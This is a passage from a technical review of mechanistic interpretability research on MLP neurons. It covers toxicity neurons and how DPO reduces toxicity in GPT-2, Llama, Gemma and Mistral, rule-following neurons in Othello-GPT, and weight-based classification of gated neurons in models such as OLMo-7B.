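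Lee and colleagues ranked all 98,304 neurons by the cosine of their output weights with the probe direction and kept the top 128. A place in the top 128 doesn't by itself show that a neuron matches the probe, since even with random weights the highest cosine would be about 0.15 and the 128th about 0.09. They therefore also looked at which tokens the neurons promote. The closest match, neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote insults such as "idiots" or "hypocritical".

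The labels become less reliable further down the ranking. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, repeated the search and found that the top tokens stopped being recognisably toxic at around rank 60, so more than half of the 128 neurons are labelled toxic only because of their cosine similarity with the probe. Even the neuron at rank 10 promotes "feminist" and related words, which are not insults. The probe may have learned the common topics of toxic comments as well as their wording.

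To confirm that these vectors matter, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the stream at the last layer while the model was generating text:

x → x − α w_out

They chose α so that the model predicted ordinary text about as well as a safety-trained version. Using neuron 770's output weights lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

This subtraction tests a direction and would give the same result if neuron 770 were never active. It is applied to every token at the end of the model, whereas the neuron is in layer 19, adds its output only when its input activates it, and affects several later layers. α can also be much larger than any activation the neuron reaches. Subtracting the direction lowers the logits of swear words, as would subtracting any other vector that points the same way. Subtracting the probe direction, which isn't the output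 of any single neuron, lowered the score further, to 0.245.

Testing the neuron means changing its activation. Yang and colleagues did so for all 128 neurons, with the same model, prompts and scoring tool:

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Subtract neuron 770's output weights at the last layer | 0.305 |
| Set all 128 neurons to zero | 0.409 |
| Set only the 36 with positive average activations to zero | 0.398 |
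| Safety training | 0.208 |

Removing everything the 128 neurons write lowers the score by 0.044. Subtracting the output weights of just one lowers it by 0.148.

In the fourth row, ablating fewer neurons reduces toxicity more. The other 92, which are most of the "toxic neurons", had negative average activations on these prompts, even though the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic output. GELU allows negative activations. When a negative activation is multiplied by output weights that point towards toxicity, it pushes the stream slightly away from toxicity, and ablation removes that push.

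### Patching the neurons that training changed

These experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for safety training. DPO takes pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, compared with the original model. Lee and colleagues trained on 24,576 pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The weights hardly changed, and each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, but the toxic neurons' average activations dropped. Lee and colleagues concluded that the small weight changes together shift the residual stream away from the inputs that activate these neurons.

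The drop in activation is real, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on it. Yang and colleagues first calculated each neuron's direct contribution. With a probe direction p of length 1, a neuron's output along p falls by

(a_before w_before − a_after w_after) · p

where w is the neuron's output weights. Among the toxic neurons, those whose positive activations had fallen accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction. This leaves out any effects that pass through later neurons, so they also used activation patching. They took the original model, set the 128 neurons to their average activations in the trained model, and let it generate text. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.404, which is 20% of the effect of training.

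If anything, the set-up favoured the toxic neurons, because Lee and colleagues had generated the toxic half of the training pairs by steering GPT-2 with the probe. Training therefore penalised text that scored highly on the same direction they used to select the neurons.

In an extended version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) trained four models. In each, they used the same method to patch the 256 neurons most aligned with that model's own toxicity probe. Their scoring tool was different, so the GPT-2 scores differ from those above.

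| Model | Original score | After DPO | 256 aligned neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Patching the neurons whose top tokens were toxic worked no better. It reproduced 2% of the effect in Llama, which had only seven such neurons, and 0.4% in Gemma, which had three.

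A high cosine shows what a neuron could write. How much the neuron contributes to a behaviour depends on how much it actually writes on the relevant text, and on what thousands of other neurons write at the same time. Neuron 770 may well write toxicity, as its label indicates, but even a very high cosine can't show that toxicity comes from neurons like it.

### Four groups of weakly aligned neurons

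To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron whose output along the probe direction fell during training. That was a little over half of all neurons in each model, from 57,501 in GPT-2 to 239,460 in Llama. They sorted these neurons by two signs. The amount a neuron writes along the probe direction is a (w_out · p), and it can fall in four ways:

| Output weights | Average activation before training | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
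|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only part of the first row. The second and fourth rows require negative activations, which are common. On these prompts, 87% of neurons in GPT-2 had a negative average activation, as did about half of the neurons in the other three models. Those three models have gated neurons, which can have negative activations of any size because one of the two factors can take either sign. In such a model, the sign of the cosine doesn't determine whether a neuron usually writes towards a feature or away from it.

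Patching all four groups lowered the toxicity score to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. These reductions were 121%, 85%, 94% and 117% as large as DPO's. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals somewhat less closely.

Patching these groups can lower toxicity more than DPO itself does because they include only neurons whose output moved away from toxicity. Training moved nearly as many neurons toward it, which partly cancels the reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that moved toward toxicity, toxicity rose in all four models, in GPT-2 from 0.545 to 0.853. This is also good evidence for the output reading, because the sign of a neuron's change along the probe direction separated the neurons that lower toxicity from those that raise it, at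 least when tens of thousands of them were patched together.

Patching replaces a varying activation with a constant, which can affect the text whatever the constant is. Fixing the same neurons at their average activation from before training would show how much of the drop comes from holding them constant.

The percentage measured for a group of neurons also depends on which other groups are patched with it. In Llama, patching the first group, about 61,000 neurons, reproduced only 3% of DPO's effect. Adding the fourth group brought this to 12%, adding the second to 41%, and adding the third to 85%, although the four groups are nearly the same size and made similar direct contributions along the probe direction. The toxicity score seems to respond little to a small shift along that direction and much more once other shifts have accumulated, so whichever group is patched last looks the most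 important. The 3.1% for Llama's 256 aligned neurons may therefore be an underestimate, because they were patched alone. Patching all four groups except those 256 would help to settle this. Either way, they would still be a tiny part of the change, at fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

The cosines did not predict which neurons training would change. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's cosine with the probe and the change in its activation was between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models. A correlation this small can coexist with a real effect because so many neurons contribute. If 100,000 neurons each push the stream one unit either way along a line at random, the total is about 300 units on average, compared with 100,000 if they all push the same way. Training therefore needs to bias the neurons only slightly towards one side to have an effect.

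Yang and colleagues used this to build an intervention that needs no safety training. This time they grouped neurons only by the signs of their cosine and original activation, then took the 55% of each group with the highest cosine ranking. They changed each of these neurons' activations by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, at or below the scores after DPO. Choosing neurons with small activations instead of high cosines worked nearly as well. The sign of the output projection was useful across half the network and mattered more than a neuron's exact rank.

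Yang and colleagues got similar results from the intervention when they replaced the trained probe with the average embedding of five toxic words minus that of five friendly ones. Toxicity, unlike the state of an Othello square, has its own tokens, so their embeddings already provide a usable direction.

A single direction may still be too coarse to represent toxicity. Yang and colleagues took the output weights of the 128 most aligned neurons in GPT-2 and extracted the three perpendicular directions that best summarise them. These corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of neurons pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. A neuron could promote insults and suppress sexual language, and its cosine with the overall probe would show only the balance between the two.

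## Testing neuron rules across Othello-GPT, 2024 to 2025

In the toxicity experiments, most of the effect came from neurons outside the group that researchers had selected. The same could be true of Othello-GPT, where Nanda had noticed a single neuron, L5N1393, because of its large effect. Two later studies examined thousands of the model's neurons. Because a program can compute the true board, the researchers could count how many patterns the neurons cover and how often a proposed rule fails.

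### A rule for neuron L1N421

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, wanted to know how the model computes the board. Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1, which follows this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

A4 is on the top edge of the board, and the other three squares are directly below it. When there are discs below A4, a move there often captures down the column. On the next player's turn, the disc on A4 and any discs it captured are "theirs". The rule needs no condition for D4 because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never blank.

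The output weights give the second half of the rule. A working note linked from the post, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, compares these weights with the "mine" direction for each square and finds that the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine".

The first half comes from the input weights, but comparing them with probe directions wasn't enough. The note instead takes the dot product of the input weights with whatever each earlier part of the model had added to the stream. These are the vectors that the model really adds, so the difference between probe and encoding directions doesn't matter. The table compares two games just after a move on A4:

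| Source of L1N421's input | B4 and C4 occupied | B4 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Layer 0 attention | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 0 neurons | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Layer 1 attention | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total, before the bias | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The embedding of the A4 token excites the neuron in both games, as does L0N260, a layer 0 neuron that is active only when A4 has just been played. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, found one such "move detector" for each playable square.

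When B4 is blank, another layer 0 neuron, L0N377, cancels this excitation. Three attention heads normally keep L0N377 inactive by passing on the information that B4 has been played. Without that information, L0N377 activates and inhibits L1N421, which explains the difference in the third row of the table. The note doesn't explain the difference in the second row, which is almost as large, or how the model takes C4 into account.

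The first version of the rule was "if A4 was just played, mark the squares below as theirs". The note reports a search for exceptions in 50 games. In 13 of them, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after the move on A4. In six of these games, one of the squares was blank and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one square was "mine", but the neuron was still active and pushed the board representation the wrong way.

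These exceptions led to the condition that B4 and C4 be occupied. The final rule fits all 50 games, but it came from those same games, so new games would have been a stronger test. The rule describes when the neuron is active and what it writes. As a statement about Othello, it is sometimes false, because a move on A4 can capture discs along the row or a diagonal without capturing any in the column.

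### How many neurons set one square

The model can tolerate these mistakes because no single neuron determines a square's colour. If p is the "mine" direction for a square, the neurons in a layer change the stream's dot product with p by

a₁(w₁ · p) + a₂(w₂ · p) + …

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w its output weights. In one of the 50 games, L1N421 was active on the sixth move, when C4 was "theirs". The attention heads in layer 1 moved C4 towards "mine" by 0.19, and the neurons in that layer moved it towards "theirs" by 0.77. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, supplied another 30%, and they also push several squares below A4 towards "theirs". The rest came from other neurons.

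Adding many unreliable signals can give a reliable result. If 15 neurons each pushed a square the right way 80% of the time, with equal strength and independent errors, their sum would have the right sign 99.6% of the time. But errors in Othello-GPT are unlikely to be independent. L1N421 and its two companions all respond to a move on A4, so they may well be wrong together when that move captures in another direction. Correcting these shared errors requires other information, such as the colours that attention heads copy from earlier positions.

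In the seven games where L1N421 pushed the wrong way, the probe still recovered the correct colours, by layer 1 in one game and by layer 3 or 4 in the others. A correct rule for one neuron therefore doesn't determine what the model represents about a square, even in that neuron's layer. To predict that, a researcher has to add up everything written along the square's direction, including contributions that cancel.

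### A bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues concluded that the model probably computes the board with many local rules like this one. One reason is that the rule for L1N421 doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, as it would if the model had one general procedure for captures. Another is that the probe's readings for individual squares often rise and fall between layers 0 and 4, as you would expect if rules that are usually right kept adding to and correcting one another. They call this "bag of heuristics" their best guess, and they couldn't rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm.

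Lin and colleagues have broader evidence for the next step, in which the model uses the board to find legal moves. L5N1393 detects one of 1,036 board patterns that make some move legal, with 15 to 18 patterns for each square. They treated every neuron as a classifier that marks a pattern as present when the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and compared its classifications with the true boards in 60,000 positions. They scored the neurons by F1, which combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

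They found 610 neurons that each had an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and dropping the restriction to a single move raises coverage to 90.6%. Neurons like L5N1393 are therefore common, although many of them respond to several patterns, while its weights suggested only one.

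Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%. The layer 7 neurons detect that a move is legal and then lower its logit, as their output weights also indicate. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons help even out the probabilities. Someone who read only their input weights would probably have guessed that they promote the move.

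Readers of the post questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code generated them. Another argued that a transformer could hardly work any other way, because the layers that compute the board at the next move can't use a previous board that is only completed in a later layer, so the model has to work with partial information.

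The first objection is convincing for legal moves. A short program can list all 1,036 patterns, and a set of neurons that covers most of them could reasonably count as a parallel version of that program. The objection is less convincing for L1N421, whose rule gives wrong answers where a correct algorithm for captures would not. The second objection is that the finding is correct but results from the architecture. If the architecture does explain the finding, it is only weak evidence about what training tends to produce.

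The directions that the rules write to may also be less separate than the rules themselves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that combines a vector for each square with a vector for each colour. It reached 99% accuracy with 52 dimensions for the 64 squares and two for the colours. It has 57.5% as many parameters as a linear probe with three vectors per square, but a linear probe needs only two per square, and compared with that version the saving is about 14%. The shared structure is real but modest, and it is compatible with many local rules writing to it.

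### A test that failed

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar tried to show directly that rule-following neurons compute captures by reading the weights of L1N1411 with the probe directions. The neuron seemed to detect a move at one end of a diagonal that captures discs as far as C2, and its output marked D3 as flipped and now "theirs".

Maar then listed every rule that describes a line of some number of "mine" discs ending at a "theirs" disc. He assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, he kept the activations of only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set all others to their averages. If those neurons compute the captures, the output of the probe for flipped squares should have changed as it does in the intact model.

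This worked no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons remained untouched. Maar calls the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He also warns that he tested a narrow set of rules and had checked his code thoroughly on only one example.

The result fits the sums described above at least as well. L1N421 isn't on Maar's list, because its rule depends on whether squares are occupied, not on their colours. His procedure would also remove any neurons that corrected the selected ones. Rules for single neurons could therefore be accurate even though a small set of neurons fails to reproduce the computation.

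### Fitting rules to activations

Singh and colleagues, whose team included two of the 2024 post's authors, automated the search for rules. They described each position with 320 yes-or-no features: whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the last move, and whether it has just flipped. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which checks up to four of these features in turn and predicts the neuron's activation from the results. They trained the trees on data from 6,000 games.

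Each path through such a tree joins up to four conditions with "and". Joining all the paths that lead to high activations with "or" gives a rule for the neuron. Researchers can also enter a pattern, such as "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine", and get a list of the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

Short rules describe 913 neurons in layer 5 well (45% of the layer), meaning that their trees had an R² above 0.7. Up to 30% of the variation in each neuron's activation is still unexplained. An F1 of 0.99 is a different standard because it only requires a neuron's activation to be above its threshold when the pattern is present, and below it otherwise, almost always. A neuron whose activation varies a lot while the pattern is present could meet the F1 standard but not the R² one.

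The trees did better than linear regression restricted to a few features. That makes sense, because a linear formula can't reproduce an "and".

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions in up to seven of the eight layers. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their averages made accuracy drop sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the model needs from these neurons, though the other neurons still ran normally and may have made up for some errors.

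A second experiment tested particular rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They set to zero all the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, the target, and measured the effect in positions with only that pattern and in positions with only the other, the control. These are the averages for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

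| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The effect is clearly specific to the pattern, but the degree depends on the measure. The probability falls twice as much for the target as for the control, while a near-total loss of the move is ten times as common. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there. With those squares included, near-total losses were about four times as common for the target as for the control.

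The control effect is not surprising if, as Lin and colleagues found, many neurons respond to several patterns for the same move. The more important limitation is that in about two thirds of target cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after every matching neuron was switched off. Other neurons, or parts of the model the trees don't describe, must also contribute to that probability.

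### Where fitted rules and weights disagree

Singh and colleagues also compared the trees with the neurons' input weights. They computed the cosine between each neuron's input weights and each probe direction for the same kinds of features, and listed the features whose cosines were more than two standard deviations from the mean. The features in the trees matched this list better than those chosen by the other fitting methods did.

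The comparison used the list from the weights as the correct answer, but when a tree and the weights disagree, either could be wrong. A feature's probe direction can have a high cosine with the neuron's weights even if the feature has no effect on the neuron. The cut-off would also select some features from pure noise, since about 15 of 320 normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean.

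The two methods have different limitations. A tree accounts for the bias and the nonlinearity, which cosines don't. But it can only use features that someone has listed, and with four questions it can't express a pattern that depends on five squares. It may also pick a feature that is only correlated with the real cause.

Lin and colleagues found "clock" neurons, whose activation depends on how far the game has progressed, regardless of which moves were played. Move number isn't among the 320 input features, so a decision tree would have to derive it from which squares are filled. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, attributes these trees' limited fit to neurons that carry several features at once.

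Weights can reveal part of what a neuron does even when no short rule fits. The explained fraction also shows how much of the input weights lies outside the board directions, while a poor R² shows only that the tree doesn't capture all of the neuron's behavior.

A tree fitted to a neuron's activations also doesn't show what the neuron writes. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activation indicated that square G2 had just flipped. The output weights of the top two wrote "G2 is theirs", which is the state of a newly flipped disc, but those of the next two had other functions related to G2. Fitting a rule can therefore replace reading the input weights, but the output weights still need to be compared with probe directions separately.

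### What a known game makes possible

Most of these tests depend on having the true board. Lin and colleagues could list all 1,036 patterns, so they could report that neurons cover 90.6% of them. In the note on L1N421, the true board made it possible to find every exception in the 50 games, including those where the neuron stayed inactive. Singh and colleagues could find positions that contained one pattern but not another.

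The rules of the game also let researchers classify the model's errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, although its top prediction is almost never illegal. Lin and colleagues had suggested checking whether the model's mistakes come from rare positions that its heuristics handle badly. With the errors sorted by type, a researcher could look for the neurons that raised the probability of each illegal move and test whether their rules had failed.

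There is no such program for ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron L20.7423 may detect text about Europe, and researchers can collect passages that fit this label. But they have no complete list of the ways a text can be about Europe, so they can't tell how many the neuron misses, or what share of the model's information about Europe depends on it.

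## Neurons with two input vectors, 2025 to 2026

Othello-GPT and GPT-2 have plain neurons, each with one vector of input weights. Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo use gated neurons, which have both a gate vector, w_gate, and a linear input vector, w_in. A probe direction therefore gives two input projections and one output projection for each gated neuron. A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, so the output projection alone doesn't show whether the neuron adds or removes a feature.

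### The formula and its signs

The activation of a gated neuron is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the neuron adds a · w_out to the stream. Here x is the normalised stream, so a researcher has to fold the normalisation's gain into both input vectors before comparing them with a probe direction. The function Swish(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is close to t when t is large and close to 0 when t is very negative. In between it dips below zero, reaching −0.278 at about t = −1.3. Gemma uses GELU instead, which has a similar shape and a minimum of −0.170. The gate is open when w_gate · x is positive and closed otherwise.

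Suppose three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional stream, and a neuron has w_gate = (1, 0, 0), w_in = (0, 1, 0) and w_out = (0, 0, 1). Each feature can be positive or negative, like the colour direction in Othello, which is positive for "mine" and negative for "theirs".

| Stream x | Swish(w_gate · x) | w_in · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (0, 0, 5.72) |
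| (3, −2, 0) | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | (0, 0, −5.72) |
| (−1, 2, 0) | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | (0, 0, −0.54) |
| (−1, −2, 0) | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | (0, 0, 0.54) |
| (−8, 2, 0) | −0.003 | 2 | −0.005 | (0, 0, −0.005) |

When the gate is open, the second feature determines whether the neuron adds or removes the third feature. When the gate is slightly closed, the effect reverses and is about a tenth as strong. The neuron practically switches off only when the gate input is very negative.

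Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out, to (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), changes the sign of every activation but leaves the last column unchanged, so the two versions are the same neuron. However, the cosine between w_out and the third feature is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second. A search for neurons that write this feature would rank the first version at the top and the second at the bottom.

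Flipping the gate vector's sign changes what the neuron computes, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently. The sign of a gate projection is therefore meaningful by itself, while the signs of the w_in and w_out projections are meaningful only as a pair. If w_in has a positive cosine with feature A and w_out has a negative cosine with feature B, then more of A leads to less of B whenever the gate is open, and this remains true if both vectors are flipped.

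Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from the token vector for "when". On a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest negative activation was −6.14 and its strongest positive activation was 2.67. A negative activation promotes "when", although the output weights alone would suggest that the neuron suppresses it. The neuron's gate opens if the residual stream doesn't already predict "when", and its linear input is negative if the stream contains time-related words.

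The pairing may also explain Davies's California neuron. Its linear input vector decoded to "California", but only strongly negative activations made that word likely. With its gate open, the neuron would lower the logit of "California" when the residual stream already pointed towards that word. The dog neuron, which promoted "dog" when positive, would raise the logit of "dog" when the stream already pointed towards "dog".

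### Comparing a neuron with itself

These two neurons differ in how their output weights relate to their own input weights, which a researcher can measure without a probe. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron's output changes the stream's dot product with w_in as follows:

w_in · (x + a w_out) = (w_in · x) × [1 + Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · w_out)]

The part in square brackets is the factor by which the neuron strengthens or weakens the direction it reads. With a gate input of 3, the factor is 1.29 if w_in · w_out is 0.1 and 0.71 if it is −0.1. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves their dot product unchanged, so the sign of the dot product isn't arbitrary, unlike the sign of an output projection.

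Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between the three vectors of every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. This took less than a minute per model. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was beyond 0.5 or −0.5, and sorted the neurons into six classes. For the gate and output vectors only the size of the cosine matters, since the sign of w_out is arbitrary. The last column comes from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B:

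| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Size of cosine of w_gate and w_out | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

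When the gate is open, enrichment neurons strengthen the direction they read and depletion neurons weaken it. The conditional versions do so only when something else opens the gate. For example, a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only if the stream also indicates that a verb comes next. Proportional change neurons write along their gate vector, and the linear input sets the amount and the sign. Orthogonal output neurons write a direction unlike either of their input vectors.

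These numbers can't be due to chance. In OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 between random vectors would be 32 standard deviations from zero, yet the conditional enrichment class alone has over 120,000 neurons.

The boundaries between the classes are less meaningful. One of the paper's examples counts as conditional because the absolute cosine between its gate and output vectors is 0.4992, while another counts as unconditional at 0.5048. The label "orthogonal" is also loose, since it covers a cosine of 0.4, which is about 26 standard deviations from zero. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the neurons individually, they found no cluster around zero. Many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred on positive or negative cosines, so they probably also strengthen or weaken what they read, though less purely.

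Cosines close to 1 or −1 are rare as well. At a cosine of 0.6, only 36% of the squared length of w_out lies along w_in. The rest may encode related information, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", which is why Gerstner and Schütze use the term "enrichment" rather than "amplification".

### Strengthening early and weakening late

Conditional enrichment dominates the early and middle layers of all 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall into one of the five classes other than orthogonal output, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80% of the neurons in those five classes are conditional enrichment neurons. Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, nearly disappear for several layers, and then become common again. OLMo-1B has many conditional depletion neurons in its middle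 layers, peaking at 17% of layer 9.

In the last few layers, the median cosine of w_in and w_out is negative, and the neurons that write along their own input vectors are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze connect this pattern with the stages of processing proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). Enrichment neurons could belong to an early stage that builds up features, and depletion neurons to a final stage, called residual sharpening, that removes whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. Both kinds of neuron appear in the layers where these stages would occur, but that is the only evidence so far. Researchers could test the connection by ablating the conditional enrichment neurons and checking whether the model still retrieves related facts. Gerstner and Schütze list ablations as future work.

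The pattern also doesn't hold for every transformer. In GPT-2, whose neurons have only one input vector, the neurons that oppose their own input are mostly in the early layers.

Researchers had noticed such neurons before. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that neurons with a negative cosine between their input and output weights might delete information. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found them while looking for neurons that pass information to one another. He compared every neuron's output weights with every neuron's input weights in GPT-2 medium and GPT-J, expecting the best matches to be in the next few layers. For most layers, the best matches were in the same layer, and many neurons matched themselves. He called those with a positive match "preserve" neurons and those with a negative match "erase" neurons.

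Kearney attributes this to the residual stream's limited capacity. A model has to remove information that is no longer useful and protect the rest from interference by other neurons that write in overlapping directions.

Kearney tested a few neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 on ordinary text. After an erase neuron added its output, the residual stream varied less along the neuron's input direction and was centred closer to zero. When the neuron was removed, the output of the whole MLP layer along that direction followed the incoming value much more closely. Preserve neurons showed the opposite pattern. The MLP's output normally followed the incoming value, and removing a single neuron made the correlation vanish or reverse. The examples are hand-picked, and Kearney didn't measure whether erasing the information changed the model's predictions, but they do show neurons behaving on real text as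 the cosine between their input and output weights suggests.

### Two input vectors for one concept

In most gated neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze found several such neurons in which both vectors seem to detect the same concept, although near-orthogonality suggests two unrelated conditions. In one layer 29 neuron of OLMo-7B, the two vectors have a cosine of −0.03. The top tokens for w_gate include "here" and "therein", and those for w_in include "here" and "in". The output weights promote "there", and the neuron activated most strongly on "here or", just before "there".

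Two orthogonal vectors can both be close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If a neuron used (1, 0) as both its gate and its linear input, it could have a large positive activation anywhere in the half of the plane where the first coordinate is positive. If it used (1, 0) as the gate and (0, 1) as the linear input, both coordinates would have to be positive, which is true in only a quarter of the plane. Interference along just one of the vectors would then not be enough to produce a large positive activation.

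The two checks can also give different results. All three vectors of one neuron in layer 25 match words related to cities. If the gate is open but the linear input is negative, the neuron promotes places that aren't cities, such as national governments. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this is useful for a word like "Paris", which can stand for the French government. They judged by eye, from lists of top tokens, whether two vectors are about the same concept. Most of the neurons they judged were ones they had selected because they expected them to be interpretable. It is not known how common double checking is.

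For probe projections, it matters because neither input cosine shows how well the neuron detects the feature. If the probe direction in the example is (1, 1), both cosines are 0.71, although the neuron is as closely tuned to that direction as two orthogonal vectors allow. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use the sum and the difference of the two vectors instead. When the gate is wide open, Swish(t) is nearly t, so the activation is roughly

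(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) = ¼ [((w_in + w_gate) · x)² − ((w_in − w_gate) · x)²]

A neuron's activation is strongly positive only when the residual stream lies along the sum of its two input vectors, and strongly negative only when the stream lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign of the activation, with opposite output directions.

It is safer to scale the gate vector and the linear input vector, w_in, to length 1 before adding them, because multiplying w_in by 10 and dividing w_out by 10 leaves the neuron unchanged but makes w_in dominate the raw sum. If the scaled vectors are orthogonal, a probe direction's cosine with their sum is the sum of its cosines with each vector, divided by √2. Two cosines of 0.71 then give about 1, and two unremarkable cosines of 0.35 give about 0.5. If the probe's cosine is 0.5 with the gate vector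 and 0 with w_in, the sum gives only 0.35, and the feature is more likely to be a condition for whatever else the neuron does.

Some evidence suggests that these combined directions describe neurons well. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 256,000 features, 93% of the layer's neurons matched at least one feature with a cosine of 0.7 or more. In a public transcoder of similar size, matched neurons typically had two such features, one for each sign. Training did not require the transcoder to learn these directions, so the match is informative. But because the transcoder was trained to imitate the layer, the match shows only that the sum and difference summarise what a neuron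 does. It does not show that either has a meaning a person would recognise.

### When the gate is closed

In February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope, a tool that sorts a gated neuron's activations by the signs of its gate input and linear input. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from its training data. For every neuron, they recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurred and saved the 16 texts with the strongest activations for each combination. This took about five days on one graphics card.

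The paper's main example is the last-layer neuron above, whose two input vectors are similar but often have dot products of opposite signs with the residual stream. Its output weights point towards the token "again", and both input vectors point away from it. The cosine between w_in and w_out is −0.85, which makes this a depletion neuron. In the most common case, its gate was open and its linear input was negative, and the strongest of these activations came before words like "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". The activation is negative in this case, so the neuron lowers the logit of "again", perhaps to keep it from competing with similar adverbs.

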